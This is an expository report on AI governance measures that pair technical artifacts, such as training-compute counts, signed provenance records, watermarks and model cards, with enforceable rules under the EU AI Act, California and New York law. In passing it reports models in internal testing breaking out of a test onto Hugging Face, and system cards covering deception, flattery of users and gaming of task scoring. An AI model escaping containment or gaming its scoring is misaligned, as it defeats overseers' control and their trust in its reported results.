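# AI safety measures that need both a technical tool and an enforceable rule

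## What a technical artifact does and what a rule adds

Many AI safety measures have two parts. One is a technical artifact, such as a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model or a signed record of where a picture came from. The other is a rule that requires someone to produce, keep, read or act on that artifact. Different people create the two parts, often years apart, and a measure that lacks either one may have no effect.

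The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes such a case. OpenAI's newly released app Sora, which generates realistic video, attached a signed record to its clips stating that AI had made them. The newspaper confirmed that one clip carried the record and posted it to eight social platforms. All eight stripped the record, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to click to open. Nothing had malfunctioned; the record's format is a voluntary industry standard, and no California law yet required platforms to keep or show such a record. The California Legislature's *AB 853 California AI Transparency Act* created that duty the same month, October 2025, but it takes effect only on January 1, 2027.

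The technical part of such a measure is an *artifact*, which is a number, document, signature, watermark or check that software or engineers produce. A *rule* specifies who must produce, keep, read or act on the artifact, and is set by law, by contract or as a condition of access. An *enforcer* is a body that can detect and penalize breaches of the rule. An artifact and a rule form a *pairing* when they depend on each other to have an effect.

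Some enforcers are private, such as a browser maker whose browser warns visitors away from websites that lack a valid security certificate. Public enforcers include the European Commission's AI Office, which polices the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California's attorney general can sue companies under the state's AI Transparency Act, which governs the marking of AI-generated content. The US Commerce Department administers export controls on most commercial technology. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests new models before release under agreements with five developers, listed in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS.

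### The artifacts

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip. CSIS mixes up the two.) For an ordinary language model, a fair estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

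where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers like the figure because a developer can work it out before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model is able to do. A *compute threshold* attaches a duty to it. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, uses 10²⁶.

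*Metadata* is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date and camera model in a photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so it makes poor evidence. A *digital signature* makes such edits detectable. The software that creates a picture computes a short fingerprint of the picture and its record, then signs the fingerprint with the signer's secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has since changed the picture or the record, the signed fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. *Content Credentials* are signed records of a file's origin and edits, in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

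A signature reveals alteration but not removal. If the whole record is deleted, an ordinary file remains, which is how a marker that the newspaper called tamperproof could disappear on all eight platforms. For this reason, some companies add a *watermark*, a signal in the pixels or the sound itself. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys metadata, but holds less information. The company now puts both metadata and a watermark on its images.

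A *model card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model, stating its uses, limits, test results and risks. For a deployed system, developers often call it a system card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A card is a weak safeguard because it describes the model at only one moment. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) gives the example of a card that still reports that a model makes things up 3% of the time after the rate in actual use has risen to 9%. The paper does not count this as a defect, since such documents were "designed to communicate, not to gate a deployment". A regulator who wants to set conditions on deployment needs a separate mechanism.

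*API access* means using a model through software that sends requests to the provider's servers in an agreed format, called an application programming interface (API). Because the model stays on those servers, the provider can log a customer's requests, slow them down or close the account. Providers can't do this with a model that anyone can download.

An account may be no more than an email address and a payment card. A *know-your-customer check*, or KYC check, ties it to a real person or company. The practice comes from banking, where banks verify who their customers are and, for companies, often who owns them, before or during service. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required AI developers and the operators of the large computing clusters they train on to run these checks too.

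### Six links from trigger to penalty

Each of these artifacts can sit unused. For one of them to change what anybody does, six things have to be in place.

1. A trigger, which settles when the duty begins. It may be a quantity of training compute, the generation of an image or a request for an account.
2. A record of the fact that the rule is about. In California, the hidden mark in a generated image must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary.
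3. Survival in transit. An origin record has to get through uploads, edits and file conversions. A safety test result has to get from the team that ran the test to the regulator.
4. A check of the record's truth, because a company may be mistaken, or may lie.
5. A recipient with a duty to act: to show a label, open an inquiry or refuse an account.
6. A cost for breach, without which the other duties are requests.

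Engineers can supply a record of a file's origin on their own. They can also do much to help that record survive, but they can't guarantee it, because the platform that receives the file controls what happens to it next. The California bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) prohibits large platforms from knowingly stripping origin data from content where keeping it is technically feasible.

Checking whether a disclosure is true also depends partly on a tool and partly on a rule. Software can verify that OpenAI signed a picture's record and that nobody has changed the record, but it cannot tell whether the picture is misleading. OpenAI warns users of its verification tool that a positive result does not confirm that content is accurate or in its proper context. A negative result is even less conclusive, because the file may have lost its mark. Model cards are harder to check, because an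 outsider who wants to confirm a claim about test results has to rerun the tests. That requires access to the model, which a developer can refuse to anyone without a legal power to demand it.

Setting the trigger is mostly a policy decision. Chips can count operations, but no measurement can determine how many should oblige a company to notify a regulator. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) takes a similar view of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It proposes that an agent should need signed evidence from independent parties before it takes a consequential action. The cryptography for this is well established, and the paper identifies the open problem as deciding which actions should require evidence and what that evidence should be. The last two links, the recipient's duty and the penalty for breach, can come only from an institution, whether a legislature or a company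 that can deny access.

Some researchers dispute this last point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that limits built into chips could make a forbidden training run physically or cryptographically infeasible, with no need for institutional compliance. If that worked, penalties for breach would matter much less, since nobody could commit one. But the paper acknowledges that its leading design still needs considerable research, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of compliant training do not yet exist at the standard governance requires. Even a working design would need an enforceable rule, because somebody must choose the limit and make every chip manufacturer install it.

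A tool can be finished before the safety measure that depends on it is complete. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, rates customer licensing and access control as deployable but notes that the rating covers only the underlying commercial technology. The rating does not cover whether outsiders can verify that a provider applies the control properly.

### The four combinations

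A measure can have both parts, either one alone, or neither.

| Artifact | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | In October 2026 OpenAI extended its origin marking to text in the EU, to comply with the AI Act. |
| Yes | No | In October 2025 a Sora clip carried a signed record that eight platforms were free to discard. |
| No | Yes | In June 2026 a US directive barred non-citizens from two Anthropic models, and the company could not apply it to foreign users alone. |
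| No | No | In October 2025 Sora's version for software developers added no mark, and California's duty to add one was ten months away. |

A measure can move from one row to another without any change in the technology. For example, the signed record on a Sora-style clip will be backed by a rule in California from January 1, 2027, when the platforms' duty begins. A measure in the top row can still fail, because the rule may cover the wrong companies or the artifact may be too weak for the job. Showing that a rule caused an improvement requires a comparison with what would have happened without it.

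A technical tool and a rule can also both exist without fitting together. California's first marking law, SB 942 of 2024, required AI companies to embed marks but did not require the marks to follow a common standard. AB 853 then required platforms to read marks, but only those that followed such a standard. A company could therefore have complied with SB 942 by using a mark that no platform had to read. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes this gap, which SB 1000 closed in September 2026 by requiring marks that work with recognized industry standards.

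### Two arguments against prescribing both parts

Some people argue that useful tools spread through market pressure and professional norms without needing a law, and the history partly supports them. Model cards began as a proposal by researchers. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images in 2024, well before the marking duties in California or the EU took effect, and C2PA has hundreds of members. CSIS finds that the state AI bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did, which suggests that legislation often follows practice. Prescriptive rules can also become outdated. Becker, the state senator who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, conceded in 2026 that the earlier law no longer accurately described the leading marking technologies, and California rewrote it within weeks of its taking effect.

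Market pressure works best where the company that pays for a step also gains from it. An AI company that signs its images earns some goodwill at small expense. A platform that labels them has to build software to read the signatures and display the labels, and may make its own feed less attractive. As one would expect, signing has spread faster than labelling. In an audit by the news site Indicator, Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 synthetic images, although its owner, Meta, had promised to label such content. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, said in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* that voluntary commitments by these companies "cannot be taken seriously". The audit also found progress since an earlier round at every platform except Instagram.

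On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that it would itself enforce labelling on Instagram and Facebook by limiting the reach of realistic AI content that creators leave unlabelled (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). This can reasonably be counted as evidence that market pressure works. But the EU's transparency duties had applied since August, and California's duty on platforms was thirty days away, so it is hard to say how much market pressure contributed.

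The other argument is that law is necessary but doesn't need to prescribe a tool. Under ordinary liability law, someone harmed by a product can sue, and the court decides whether the company took reasonable care. Legislators don't need to understand watermarking. The developer, who understands its system better than any regulator, chooses the precaution that prevents the most harm for the money, and the standard of reasonable care rises as better tools appear. This avoids the trouble California had with SB 942.

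Liability deters well when victims can see the harm, identify who caused it and collect damages. These conditions often fail with AI. The target of a faked video may be unable to find out which company's model produced it. Current US state bills on powerful models define a catastrophe as dozens of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A small developer could not pay for that, so the threat of a judgment many times its assets would deter it little more than the threat of bankruptcy. Liability also depends on technical artifacts. A claimant who has to prove where an image came from, or what a developer knew about a model's risks before release, will need an origin record or a test report, and someone must have had a reason to make and keep it before the harm occurred.

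## Setting a compute threshold and getting models reported

Developers can calculate a model's training compute with little extra work, since they need the figure anyway to plan and pay for the training run. It is harder to agree on what to count and to keep the threshold at a level that still covers the models lawmakers worry about.

### Working out the number

The estimate of training compute given earlier can be written as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, a model multiplies a value by each active parameter and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. This takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

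The word "active" matters because many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters process each token. A model with 10¹² parameters, of which 10¹¹ are active for any given token, takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 10¹¹. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula with total parameters, but only for "dense" models, in which every parameter is active. Applying that version to the mixture-of-experts model above would overstate its compute tenfold.

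Suppose that a developer plans a model with 10¹¹ active parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ training tokens. The main training run will need

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just under the EU's line of 10²⁵. The developer then trains the model further, so that it follows instructions and writes better code, and spends another 20% of the original compute on this. That adds 1.8 × 10²⁴ and brings the total to 1.08 × 10²⁵, over the line. Even an extra 12% would have been enough. A developer that looked only at its main run would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to report.

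Later training is also where the formula fits worst. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and the software adjusts the parameters according to how well the attempts did. Generating a token takes only two operations per parameter, and some attempts never lead to an adjustment. It can be easier to count from the hardware instead:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved.

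The Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that training achieves half of that. At that rate, the main run in the example would take about 5 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for three weeks.

Providers may use either method, or any other, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports 1.08 × 10²⁵, the true figure could therefore be anywhere between about 7.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, and two careful engineers could put the example model on opposite sides of the threshold. A developer this close to the threshold would be wise to notify.

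### What each law counts

The AI Act refers to cumulative compute, which the European Commission takes to mean all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces), unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to produce all 100. Safety tests and exploratory research do not count, nor do failed experiments whose results the developer discards. The Commission treats everything that the same provider builds on one large training run as a single model, so a company can't restart the count by renaming the next version.

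Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, and the Commission lets the provider leave out the compute that trained the larger model. This makes some sense, because otherwise a model small enough for a phone would be counted as using all the compute that trained the larger one. But a company could also get around the threshold by training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, keeping it in-house, and selling a distilled version whose own count is below 10²⁵.

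It is unclear whether any obligations would apply to the large model in that case. A legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), notes that the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It describes this as a structural gap and cites the OpenAI models that were still in internal testing when they broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

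California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data or distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The 2023 US executive order set a compute threshold without defining which compute counted toward it, but the rule the Commerce Department later proposed included fine-tuning in its definition of training.

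Because of these differences, a developer that generates large amounts of private synthetic data could exceed a compute threshold under the EU's counting method but fall below the same threshold under California's.

### How an outsider could check a declared figure

Anyone who knows N and D can quickly redo the multiplication. Outsiders can read N from a downloadable model's published files but must rely on the developer's figure for D. Developers of closed models usually keep both secret. The leading laboratories keep their training compute confidential for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

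Outsiders therefore estimate from indirect evidence, such as what a company charges for a model and which chips it rents, and their estimates can be far off. In December 2026 McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, one of those people, explained his error in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks that several of those models took less than 10²⁶. He suspects that he was wrong about the number format used in training, how efficiently the chips ran and how many tokens the company used per parameter. Each assumption was reasonable, but together they produced an error of more than a factor of three. An estimate this rough can't show that a company has misreported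 a model near a threshold.

Hardware records are more promising. The size of a computing cluster and how long it ran set an upper limit on the compute used to train any model there, and a chip seller, landlord or power company can help confirm both figures. But a cluster runs many jobs, so the limit may be far above the compute used for any one model. An auditor needs the company's own logs to work out how much each model used.

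*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such logs could work. Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in chip-hours. Each entry would record the type of job, who ran it, and the chips, model and data it used. The company would then publish totals by category. Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. The logs are meant to measure how a company divides its compute between research and other work, but an auditor could also use them to add up one model's chip-hours and convert the total to FLOP.

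No law yet requires a database of this kind, but Anthropic has voluntarily moved some way towards one. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute and announces plans to embed outside evaluators with access to its internal systems and data. Those evaluators could in principle check a declared figure for training compute against the company's records. However, they would be there by invitation, and a company that intended to misreport would be unlikely to invite them.

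### The US reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, because a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the file of trained parameters) and how they protected them, and share the results of safety tests.

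The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations a second to report its location and total power, which gave officials a way to cross-check what developers told them. A cluster at that limit would need 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, and about twice as long at a realistic speed. If a company had registered such a cluster but declared no large model after a year, officials would have had reason to ask how it was using the cluster.

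The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used these powers to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems, including safety test results. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security also ran a pilot survey. The government did not publish the reports, so the public does not know what companies disclosed. No model released while the order was in force is publicly known to have passed 10²⁶ operations, so the reports may have mostly concerned plans and computing clusters.

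In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Every quarter, a company would have had to tell the bureau if it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or acquired a cluster above the hardware limit, or planned to do so within six months. The bureau could then have sent the company detailed questions. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the bureau never completed the rule. A separate Commerce rule, issued that month, applied export controls to the weights of closed models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

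After the revocation, developers kept counting operations, but no federal rule required them to report the result. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a future president could restore the duty by executive order, and a later one could remove it just as quickly. Congress could have given the duty a firmer basis by statute.

### Notification and rebuttal in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in legislation, and the European Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model above the lower threshold that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose model, and its provider has basic documentation duties. This threshold is only indicative, so a system that used 10²⁴ FLOP but can only transcribe speech does not count. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities",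 defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as posing systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm to things like public health and security, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk.

The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects a provider to estimate its total before the main training run begins. A notice can therefore arrive months before there is a model to test. In the worked example, the main run alone would not have required a notice, so the two weeks would have started when the developer knew that the further training would take the model over the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider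 reached it.

A provider may argue in the same notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission expects evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The provider can't rely on promised safeguards, because the Commission considers a risk that has to be controlled to still be a risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

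Providers of models just above the threshold should find rebuttal easier over time, because the Commission says that the bar for "high-impact" will rise as the best models improve. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2023, but its provider would have a good case for rebuttal today unless the model was unusually efficient. The threshold only determines who has to make the argument, so the EU's rule is less rigid in this respect than its critics sometimes suggest.

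The number of models that providers have reported to the European Commission does not appear to be public. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, it must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no list seems to have appeared. The Commission says only that its AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025, when the duty to notify began, and has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission gained the power to impose penalties a year later.

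For comparison, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, using estimates of a kind that McCandlish considers too high. The AI Office's first information requests, in August 2026, reportedly went to more than 30 providers, but 虎嗅网 notes that the Commission did not release their names. Without the list, a rival company or a journalist cannot tell whether a model is missing from it. Publishing it would take the Commission little effort and would let outsiders help detect missing models.

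### The 10²⁶ line in California and New York

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

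But SB 53 does not require developers to report their compute figures. Each developer decides privately whether it has crossed the threshold, and if it decides that it hasn't, the state receives no information that could show it is wrong. The EU's notice at least gives officials a compute figure and a method that they can question.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Accounts of the start date conflict because the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after signature. The amendments also brought most of the law into line with California's, including the $500 million revenue test. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, a stricter deadline than California's 15 days for incidents that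 pose no imminent danger.

| Measure | Line | What the developer must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological data) | Training plans, security and safety tests, to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| Proposed Commerce rule | 10²⁶ operations | Past and planned training runs, every quarter | Never completed |
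| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The compute estimate and its method, within two weeks | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Public documents, risk summaries and incidents, but no compute figure | Applies since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Public documents, and incidents within 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |

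### Do efficiency gains make thresholds obsolete?

The main objection to all these lines is that a fixed number of operations buys more ability every year. Researchers keep finding better training methods, so a capability that takes a vast training run today will take a smaller one later. If a capability now needs C operations, the threshold is T, and better methods divide the necessary compute by g each year, then the capability drops below the threshold after

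t = ln(C/T) / ln(g) years.

In his comment, Nesov supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0, one of the strongest models of 2026, needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods which became available during the year cut the requirement to about a third. If that rate of improvement continued, a developer could match Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ operations after one year and with 10²⁵ after a little over three. These inputs are guesses, but the formula shows how sensitive a threshold is to the rate of progress. If g, the yearly improvement factor, were 6 instead of 3, 10²⁵ operations would be enough in less than two years.

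Until recently, this was largely a worry about the future and about small developers catching up with where the leaders had been a few years earlier. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published evidence that the leaders' own models were falling below the threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives data on the company's training runs. According to backslashN, the post states that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP and "in many cases they used considerably less". McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes training after the main run. IT之家 reports that he was referring to most of the Claude models released in 2026, some of which had advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

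This is a serious failure for the laws that use 10²⁶, because they are meant for the most powerful models and the threshold misses several that were among the most powerful when they came out. In California, the duty to publish a report before release applies to each model separately, so most of the 2026 Claude models would not have triggered it. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough, and Nesov thinks the company's largest models are above it. McCandlish warned that using 10²⁶ alone could leave out strong models, and said that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

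The evidence is weaker against the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Most of the Claude models are under 10²⁶, but nearly all of them could still be over 10²⁵, and McCandlish expects that a threshold at that level would cover more of them. He still considers compute an important foundation of AI research, but he objects to laws based only on the size of a single training run.

Many improvements in training work best at large scale, which partly answers the fear that small developers will soon slip under any compute threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If improvements follow this pattern, a developer with few chips gains less from published research than the leading companies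 do. A threshold could therefore still separate large developers from small ones, but it could miss a large company whose models are just below it, since such a company gets nearly the full benefit.

Some proposals would be weakened more than the existing laws. Several schemes for international agreements assume that governments could monitor every computing cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters are nearly sufficient, and another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than the designers of one such scheme assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which nobody has established.

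### Lower lines and other triggers

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic supported SB 53 and described 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the change might affect it more than most of them. That makes the proposal more credible than one that mainly burdened rivals. By the formula above, though, a tenfold cut offsets only about two years of efficiency gains if efficiency triples annually, so somebody needs the power to keep adjusting the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In California, a state department will recommend updates every year from 2027, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

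Lower compute thresholds also cover more companies, which is why Anthropic's proposal is limited to large developers. California and New York already use revenue to separate large developers from small ones, but only among those with a model above 10²⁶ operations. A company with billions in revenue and no such model has no obligations under these laws. Revenue would answer the efficiency objection only if it were an alternative to the compute threshold or were combined with a much lower one.

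There is a good case for looking at the whole company rather than at single training runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Under the Commission's assumptions about the H100 chip, and at a price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $112 million, or about 0.3% of a year's spending. A threshold for single runs therefore measures a very small part of such a company's computing, and the company can do a great deal of research without any one model crossing the threshold.

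Spending is probably a better test than revenue, because a laboratory with rich investors can train a powerful model without a product or any revenue. The RAISE bill of June 2025 would have covered such a laboratory, because it defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The amendments replaced that test with revenue, which is easier to verify from a company's accounts but lets such laboratories avoid the heavier duties.

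A more direct approach is to regulate models by what they can do. EU law already does this, because its criterion is high-impact capability and compute only creates a presumption that a model has it. But capability is hard to define in advance and impossible to test before training. The European Commission considered listing the abilities that make a model general-purpose and decided this wasn't feasible, although it may use benchmarks in the future. Developers can also underestimate their own models by testing them poorly, and those that want to avoid regulation have little reason to be thorough.

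Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure that lies between compute and capability. It shows how well a model predicts text after its main training run. It can be used to forecast how strong the model will be, and unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in the training method. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, from which models gain much of their skill at science and programming. A regulator would also have to specify the text on which everyone measures loss, because some text is easier to predict.

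The last option is to let a regulator designate individual models. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users. This lets the Commission cover efficient or distilled models that fall below the threshold. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives state officials an equivalent power.

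Designation is slower than a threshold, and it requires an official who already knows enough about a model to justify designating it. The models that most need designation are those whose developers had no duty to notify anyone. If a lower compute threshold triggered a very light duty, such as filing a one-page notice, the regulator would learn that these models exist. Heavier obligations could then depend on what the models turn out to be capable of.

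## Making model documentation complete enough to check

Officials learn from a compute notice that a model exists and roughly how much computing went into it. To judge the model, they also need to know what data the developer trained it on, how the developer tested it and what the results were. Developers have published such information in model cards for years, but even a long card can contain few statements that an outsider could check.

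### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages, divided into nine sections, with every model they release. One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for software that detects smiles in photographs. Most accounts date the format to 2019 because the paper was presented at a conference that January.

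| Section | What the developer writes | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, the version, type and license | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos or adding cartoon smiles; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Tests cover age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
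| Metrics | How the developer measures performance, and why | Four error rates, such as the share of smiling faces that the software misses |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details for the training data, where possible | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates by age and gender, with margins of error |
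| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and advice to users | No results by race or skin type |

The breakdown by group is the most important part of the card. When the detector reported a smile on an older man, it was wrong unusually often, and an average over everyone would have hidden this. Anyone with the model could repeat the test, because the photos are public and the card gives the score (0.5) above which the detector counted a face as smiling.

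The format is much weaker on training data. Mitchell and colleagues let companies withhold proprietary data and give only basic facts about it, as they did in their other example, a detector of abusive comments. They also conceded that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and recommended outside audits as a complement.

A chatbot has too many uses for a model card to report tests of each one, and some of its possible harms are severe, so system cards added a range of safety tests. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models of 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered biological and cyber risks, the model's tendency to deceive or flatter users, and attempts by outside organizations to make it misbehave. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 covered the risks of letting the model act on its own, cases where it gamed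 the scoring of a task, and the model's welfare. Meta's documents gave more space to environmental impact, and xAI's to the requests its model refuses.

These additions made the documents more relevant to safety but not much easier to check. Wan, Klyman and colleagues found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that developers often leave out details others would need to repeat their tests.

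### What developers wrote without a mandate

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covers their early years. It examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, had a card, although these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. An automated search for the standard sections found one on training in 74.3% of the cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections reported results, which suggests that about 4% of all cards gave test results in their evaluation section. Evaluation sections were more common among the most popular models, appearing in 47 of the top 100 cards.

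The effort of writing a card doesn't explain these gaps very well. In an experiment, one of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Downloads of these models increased moderately relative to 92 similar models, comparing the three weeks before and after the cards were added. So a developer could expect to gain some users from less than an hour's work. But nobody can run new safety tests, the most demanding part of good documentation, in 40 minutes.

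Liang and colleagues also found that only 2% of cards had a section on environmental impact, and that model-building tools had written about 85% of these sections automatically. This is a useful hint for anyone designing a mandatory form, because a field that training software can fill in doesn't depend on an engineer remembering it.

More recent samples also have large gaps. In *AI Model Cards*, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues read 90 popular cards from four repositories in April 2025. Only 36 contained evaluation data, 39 described the training data and 15 warned of misuse. Mamirov and colleagues found more information in the 100 Hugging Face cards they studied. Over 90% described the model's design, and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially.

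But across those cards and the five system cards, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and even license terms appeared under eight. This is manageable when reading one card, but someone comparing hundreds can't easily tell whether a developer has omitted a topic or put it under an unusual heading. Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 standard fields in a format that software can read.

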